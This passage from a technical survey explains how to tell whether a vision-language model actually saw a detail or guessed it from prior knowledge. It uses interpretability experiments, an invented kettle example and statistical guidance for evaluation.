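The most influential heads were in the first layer, and the top two were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which share a language model. Heads this early may just pass on the number in the prompt, in which case disabling them is much like deleting the "4" from the question. Rudman and colleagues checked that the altered models could still copy a sentence from the prompt, but that sentence named an object and contained no number. A tester could check this by asking the altered model which number the prompt mentioned.

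In either case, the models could count the objects and gave the wrong number because of the prompt. The study can't show how often a wrong number comes from a failure to count, because it left out the pictures in which the models had miscounted the objects.

### Where the pictured colour competes with the usual one

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made the dataset of recoloured objects that the blue-banana experiments also used. They showed models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" At each layer, they translated the state of the last token into words to see which colour scored highest.

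When the question was about most strawberries, the usual colour tended to rank above the pictured colour at first, then below it in the middle-to-late layers. This switch occurred in 58 percent of the colour examples for LLaVA-Next, but only 25 percent for Qwen2-VL and 11 percent for Janus-Pro.

They also made a steering direction by subtracting the last token's state for the "most" question from its state for the "this" question, and averaging over the dataset. Adding it at four consecutive layers shifted 90 to 94 percent of answers, depending on the model, from the usual colour to the pictured one. Subtracting it shifted only 46 to 57 percent the other way. For questions about which of two objects was bigger, the rates were 67 to 86 percent towards the picture and 28 to 52 percent away from it.

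This direction probably determines which question the model answers. It is an average over objects of many colours, so it can hardly contain "blue" specifically. If a redirected answer is "blue", the colour must come from what the model had encoded about that picture, which is good evidence that the colour was available.

Lietzow and colleagues used much the same pair of questions to look for the heads responsible in models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Disabling 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the heads, depending on the model, changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that gave the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those that gave the pictured one. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from prior knowledge.

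But Lietzow and colleagues kept only examples where the model answered both questions correctly, and the usual colour was the right answer to the question about what is usual. The heads may therefore help the model follow the question. The experiment doesn't show that disabling them would stop a model from calling a blue banana yellow when asked about that banana. When they chose heads by comparing pictures instead of questions, disabling those heads changed up to 40.6 percent of the picture-based answers, so these answers aren't always as robust.

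The two studies differ on timing. Lietzow and colleagues found that copied states could redirect answers towards the picture 3 to 19 layers earlier than towards the prior, while Golovanevsky and colleagues usually saw the prior lead first. Translating early states into words is less reliable, because it applies the model's output step to states that aren't yet in the form that step normally receives. Copying is better evidence of when a state can change the answer. In both studies, the decisive competition between picture and prior occurs in roughly the second half of the decoder.

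### What copying shows about blue bananas

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied why models asked about a picture sometimes give an object's usual colour instead of the colour shown. In nine models, they copied internal states from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying the states for every token at the chosen layer changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one.

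They take this as proof that the layer affects the decision, but replacing every token would have much the same effect at any layer. They also stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction, but we should expect this when all the copied states come from normal pictures.

Copying only the image tokens changed 51 to 84 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 2 percent for copying only the text tokens and 0 to 1 percent for copying only the last token. At that layer, the answer therefore depended mostly on the colour encoded in the image tokens.

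This result is for pictures the models got right. To correct errors, the researchers added the average difference between the states for recoloured and normal pictures. The table shows the results on 293 new pictures, using the best of the five layers tried for each model.

| Model | Errors before (approximate) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 6 | 2 |
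| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 | 1 |

A more selective version, which adjusted 100 learned features separately, turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but didn't correct more errors. Most of the errors remained with either version. The colour may still have been present in those cases, because the average difference between pictures is a crude way to strengthen one particular colour.

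### Was the detail missing or overruled?

Correcting a false description doesn't always show whether the model had missed the detail or a prior had outweighed it. Suppose the prior contributes +5 to the log-odds of "yellow" against "blue" and the visual evidence contributes −4, so the total is +1 and the model answers "yellow". Strengthening the evidence by half would bring the total to −1, and halving the prior would bring it to −1.5, so either change would correct the answer to "blue".

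Comparing the encoding in errors with the encoding in right answers is more informative. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how far apart a model's states were for the recoloured and normal versions of each picture. The average distance for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for errors, depending on the model, and the distance predicted individual outcomes barely better than chance (an area under the curve of 0.53). Together with the results from the probes described earlier, this makes overruling the better explanation for most of these colour errors.

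They also report that the final gap between the two colours' scores predicted success much better, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But they define success as a final gap in favour of the pictured colour, so this finding adds little.

| Error | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The usual colour for a recoloured object | Overruled | The pictured colour is about as readable in errors as in right answers |
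| A false number repeated from the prompt | Overruled | The model counts correctly when asked neutrally |
| A small or distant object overlooked | Often missing | Even probes on the vision encoder detect such objects less well |
| An activity attributed to the wrong people | Partly missing | The model detects both activities but often accepts the wrong pairing |
| An absent object that fits the scene | Unclear | There is little sign that the model registered the absence |

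The last row matters most for invented objects. When a model reports a kettle on a bare stove, there is no kettle to encode, so a prior can have overruled the encoding only if the model had encoded the stove as bare. In Zhang's study of wrong answers to yes/no questions, a middle layer had favoured the right answer in fewer than 5 percent of the cases where the model wrongly answered "yes". When LLaVA-1.5 reported an absent object, its vision encoder was right only about 15 percent of the time. Both results fit a failure to encode the object's absence at least as well as they fit a prior overruling that encoding.

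Ren and colleagues nevertheless attribute invented objects mainly to the language model's priors, and propose adjusting the model's output scores to reduce these inventions. At each word, the simplest version of their method doubles the model's scores with the picture and subtracts its scores without the picture. Versions of the method raised accuracy on POPE by up to 6.5 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.2 for Qwen-VL, so the language priors do seem to contribute to these models' errors.

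But this correction strengthens the gist along with the local evidence. In the earlier sum, it gives

2 × (text + gist + local evidence) − text = text + 2 × gist + 2 × local evidence

In the invented kitchen, a model with no local evidence had odds of 3 to 1 for a kettle, compared with 1 to 4 from the question alone. The correction would raise its odds to 36 to 1. The method can therefore reduce errors that come from the wording while making the model more likely to insert details from the gist of the scene.

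An intervention could help settle the last row of the table. A tester could take pictures of bare stoves where the model reports a kettle, and replace the internal states over the stove with those from a bare-stove picture that the same model answers correctly. If the false kettle disappears, the original encoding of the stove was probably at fault. If it remains, and disappears only when the tester weakens the prior, it is more likely that the prior overruled the encoding. The copied states should come from an equally typical kitchen, since image tokens also carry information about the overall scene.

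### Unnatural states

A large edit can put a model into a state that no image would produce, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Restoring a component amid that noise may have a different effect than it would with an ordinary image.

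States copied from a matched photograph are realistic on their own, but the combination of states from two runs may not be. Replacing an attention head's output with its average, as Rudman and colleagues did, usually disrupts the model less than replacing it with zeros.

Huang and Wang's results show how an edit can go too far. One of their methods removed the original country's directions and added an average of the new country's directions. As they included more directions, the old capital became less likely, but so did the new one. A tester who counted only how often the old capital, "Ottawa", disappeared would have mistaken this for an improvement. It helps to increase an edit in small steps and check that the intended answer becomes steadily more likely before the model's other answers deteriorate.

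### Backup pathways

If disabling a component changes nothing, the model may still depend on the detail through another route. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, copying the text tokens alone changed no answers, and copying the image tokens alone changed 57 percent. Copying both changed 82 percent, so the text tokens must have carried some of the colour information too.

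Huang and Wang found a larger gap when they compared flags with a plain grey image. Copying the parts of the states that lay along 35 directions for the country from the flag run into the grey-image run restored the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. But those parts were also necessary for the original answer in only 15 percent of cases. In most cases, the model could find the capital without them. Across the three model families they tested, larger models' answers depended less on the selected parts.

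A tester should replace several components together, including the text tokens, before concluding that a caption doesn't depend on a detail. Editing the picture is a useful check because it changes the evidence for every pathway at once. If the caption changes when the tester replaces the kettle in the photograph but not when they replace one set of states, they have probably missed a pathway.

### Models that outsiders can't open

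All these methods require access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't use them on the strongest closed models. Most of the models tested have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. Larger models depended less on particular components, so a circuit found in a small model may not work the same way in a much larger one.

Developers of closed models can run these interventions themselves or give outside testers the access to run them. Without that access, a tester can still change the picture, but if the description stays the same, the tester can't tell from that whether the model failed to encode the change or encoded it but relied on a prior instead.

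## Combining the tests: one example from caption to verdict

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A retro kitchen with a red kettle on the stove." This example and its results are invented. The kitchen has a chequered floor and a rounded cream fridge, and it does have a red kettle on the stove. Nothing else in the picture is red.

A tester should treat "kettle" and "red" as separate claims, because a model can see an object and guess its colour. *HALP* (2026) also found, across eight models, that errors about attributes were harder to detect than errors about objects.

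The tester looks at the photograph first, because a wrong answer key would invalidate the later tests. The blind test is next because it is easy to run and suggests which answer the model is likely to give without the picture. The tester then changes the picture, which settles most cases. Tests that need the model's weights come last, and only if the outputs don't settle the question. In this example, the tester asks each question 20 times, each time in a new conversation.

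| Test | Result for "kettle" | Result for "red" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption the original photograph | "Kettle" in 18 of 20 | "Red" in 17 of 20 | Outputs |
| Ask without the image | "Kettle" in 11 of 20 | "Red" in 2 of 20, mostly "silver" | Outputs |
| Erase the kettle, or recolour it blue, and caption again | "Kettle" in 1 of 20 after erasing | "Red" in 14 of 20 and "blue" in 4 after recolouring | Outputs |
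| Put the blue kettle in a plain white kitchen | "Kettle" in 19 of 20 | "Blue" in 18 of 20 | Outputs |
| Ask about absent things that fit the scene | "Yes" to 3 of 20 absent objects and 18 of 20 present ones | "Yes" in 15 of 20 when asked if the blue kettle is red | Outputs |
| Offer a choice between red and blue | Not needed | Right in 20 of 20 for the red kettle and 15 of 20 for the blue | Outputs |
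| Record the probability of the word | 0.94 | 0.92 | Token probabilities |
| Train a probe on other kitchens | Finds a kettle in the original and none after erasing | Reads "blue" after recolouring | Open weights |
| Copy in states from a matched picture | With a saucepan's states, "saucepan" in 17 of 20 | With the blue kettle's states, still "red" in 15 of 20 | Open weights |
| Weaken the model's "retro kitchen" direction | Not needed | "Blue" for the blue kettle rises from 4 to 15 of 20 | Open weights |

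### How the verdict changes

The caption's claims about the kettle and its colour are both true, but the caption alone doesn't show whether the model saw or guessed either detail. The blind test then suggests the wrong answer for both. Without the image, the model often says "kettle", so the kettle looks like a guess, but it hardly ever says "red", so the colour looks as if it came from the picture.

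Changing the picture reverses both conclusions. Once the tester erases the kettle, almost no captions mention it, so the model's report of a kettle depended on the one in the picture, even though the model could often have guessed it. But most captions still call the kettle red after the tester turns it blue. The colour came from the picture indirectly, because the picture showed a retro kitchen and the model associates retro kettles with red. The tester can check this by adapting a question from Lietzow and colleagues, who asked models what colour an object usually is. When shown the kitchen without its kettle and asked what colour a kettle there would probably be, the model answers "red" 17 times out of 20.

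Real models show the same pattern. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count things in edited pictures, such as the legs of a pig with an extra one. Replacing the picture with a grey rectangle changed 94.6 percent of its answers, which would suggest that it was using the picture. But when the model drew a different number of boxes around the counted parts in the edited picture than in the original, its answer changed only 10.9 percent of the time. The picture itself prompted the familiar count, which the model gave for 76 percent of the edited pictures but for only 17 percent of the same questions without a picture.

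In the plain white kitchen, the model now calls the same blue kettle, at the same size, blue in 18 of 20 captions, so it can detect the kettle's colour. It also can't have taken the red from another object, since there were no red objects, though this could happen in busier pictures. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that most models named the colours in counterintuitive images correctly only about 30 percent of the time, and suggests that they either attach colours to the wrong objects or fall back on priors.

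The questions about absent objects support the verdict on the kettle. Their hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of 2.3 and almost no bias, so this model doesn't answer "yes" to every object that suits a kitchen, though it does accept a colour that suits one. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) reports that three small models accepted absent colours in 32 to 47 percent of cases. A model's bias towards "yes" on a blank image correlated only weakly with its mistakes about attributes (0.07 to 0.18), and the paper concludes that language priors don't drive these errors. But a blank image shows no kitchen, so that comparison can't rule out expectations that come from the scene.

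The choice between red and blue shows that the model encodes the colour, without any need to inspect its weights. The model is right in 35 of 40 cases, whereas always answering "red" would be right half the time. Its confidence is about the same for both words, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

A tester with no access to the weights could stop here. The model saw the kettle and reported it. "Red" was true but mostly a guess from the gist, although the model had encoded the colour. The few "blue" captions suggest that the encoded colour sometimes affects the caption.

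The probe and the interventions support this result and help explain it. When the kettle is blue, the image tokens encode its colour, and the colour appears in the caption once the tester weakens the model's expectations about retro kitchens. So in the blue version, those expectations overrode the encoded colour. The tester should copy the states of all the tokens over the kettle at once. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang replaced the state at one token position at a time, and no single combination of position and layer changed more than 1 answer in 50. That may only mean that the information was spread over many tokens.

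### Matching results to diagnoses

| Diagnosis | Without the image | Detail changed, scene kept | Scene changed, detail kept | Inside the model | Are outputs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and reported | Any answer | Report follows the change | Report stays | Copying another object's states changes the report | Yes |
| Guessed from text | Same answer | Report stays | Report stays | Copying the detail's states has no effect | Yes |
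| Guessed from gist | Often a different answer | Report stays | Report changes | Copying the detail's states has little effect | Yes |
| Misread | Any answer | False report goes when the look-alike goes | Report usually stays | Probe finds the shape but not the right object | Usually |
| Encoded but overruled | Often the expected, false answer | Report keeps the expected answer | Report may become right | Probe finds the true detail, and weakening the prior corrects the report | Only if an easier question gets the right answer |
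| Undecided because image and prior agree | Often the same true answer | Not yet tried | Not yet tried | A probe that finds the detail doesn't settle it | Yes, once someone changes the picture |

The diagnoses can overlap, because an overruled report is also a guess, made by a model that had the right information. If the model had also failed the choice between red and blue, we couldn't have told from its outputs alone whether it had encoded the blue.

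Ding and colleagues sort answers using only the model's outputs, by asking it to draw a box around the object in question. A right answer with a wrong box counts as "right without seeing". This can badly mislabel answers when a model is poor at drawing boxes. On questions about small objects, InternVL3.5-8B drew an acceptable box 0.5 percent of the time but answered 53 percent correctly, so nearly all its right answers got that label. Giving it more image tokens raised its accuracy to 70 percent while its boxes stayed almost as bad, so it must have been seeing more than its boxes indicated. Models also sometimes drew a box where an erased object had been, so drawing a box doesn't prove that a model saw the object.

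### From one kitchen to a verdict on the model

Twenty runs on one photograph are decent evidence about that photograph but only weak evidence about the model in general, because this kettle may be unusually easy to see or the edit may have left a trace.

More runs don't fix this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between pictures + variance between runs ÷ runs per picture) ÷ number of pictures

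In Miller's example, where items range evenly from impossible to certain, the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. With those values, running 2,000 pictures once each gives a variance about seven times smaller than running 100 pictures 20 times each, although both produce 2,000 answers.

Now suppose that a model says there is a kettle in 60 percent of kitchens with one and 50 percent of kitchens without. The 95 percent margin on the 10-point difference is

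1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

With 100 pictures per condition, the margin of error is 13.7 points, so the true difference could be between −4 and 24 points. Because that range includes zero, 100 pictures aren't enough to show that the kettle makes a difference here. With 1,000 per condition, the margin is 4.3 points and the range is 6 to 14.

Pairing the pictures reduces the margin of error. Suppose the tester erases the kettle from each kitchen, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no" in 15 percent of pairs and from "no" to "yes" in 5 percent. The difference is still 10 points, with a margin of 8.5 points for 100 pairs and 2.7 for 1,000. To detect a true difference of this size four times out of five, the tester would need about 150 pairs, compared with about 385 pictures per condition if the pictures were unpaired. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the paired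 answers agree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed to compare two language models by about half.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula which implies that a test with 200 pairs, a fifth of which change, would miss a true 9-point difference one time in five. Finding no significant difference in a test of that size is therefore poor evidence that a model was guessing.

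Two further corrections widen the margins. Ten questions about each of 100 kitchens aren't 1,000 independent items, and Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error. The usual formula also fails for small samples. It gives a margin of zero when a model is right 20 times out of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, which in that case runs from 84 to 100 percent.

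Suppose the tester now recolours kettles in 500 retro kitchens and 500 plain ones, and the captions follow the change in 22 percent of the retro kitchens and 90 percent of the plain ones. The margins of error are under 4 points, so the results support the verdict that the model usually reports the colour it sees in plain kitchens and usually guesses in retro ones. An average over both would hide this difference. The verdict may not hold for street scenes. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), large models estimating physical measurements from pictures beat a text-only model on one collection but not on another.

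### The commonest mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm each mistake does, so this order is a judgement based on how much work a tester would have to redo.

1. Using only pictures where the image and the prior agree. Every answer is then compatible with guessing, and the tester has to start again with new pictures.
2. Trusting the answer key. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the photographs behind POPE and found that 9.3 percent of the objects listed as present weren't visible and another 13.8 percent were debatable. With corrected labels, one model fell from first to tenth place out of 17.
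3. Treating a changed answer after removing or damaging the whole picture as proof that the model saw the detail. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang found that blurring the whole picture left Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probabilities nearly unchanged in 6 percent of cases, against about 42 percent when only the relevant part was blurry.
4. Testing too few pictures. The existing results are still usable, but the tester has to collect more.
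5. Scoring "a red kettle" as one claim. If the tester kept the captions, rescoring them is easy, but the recoloured pictures may still be missing.
6. Reading a successful probe as evidence that the caption used the detail. An intervention or an edited picture can still settle the question.
7. Giving weight to high confidence. Here the tester only has to ignore a number.
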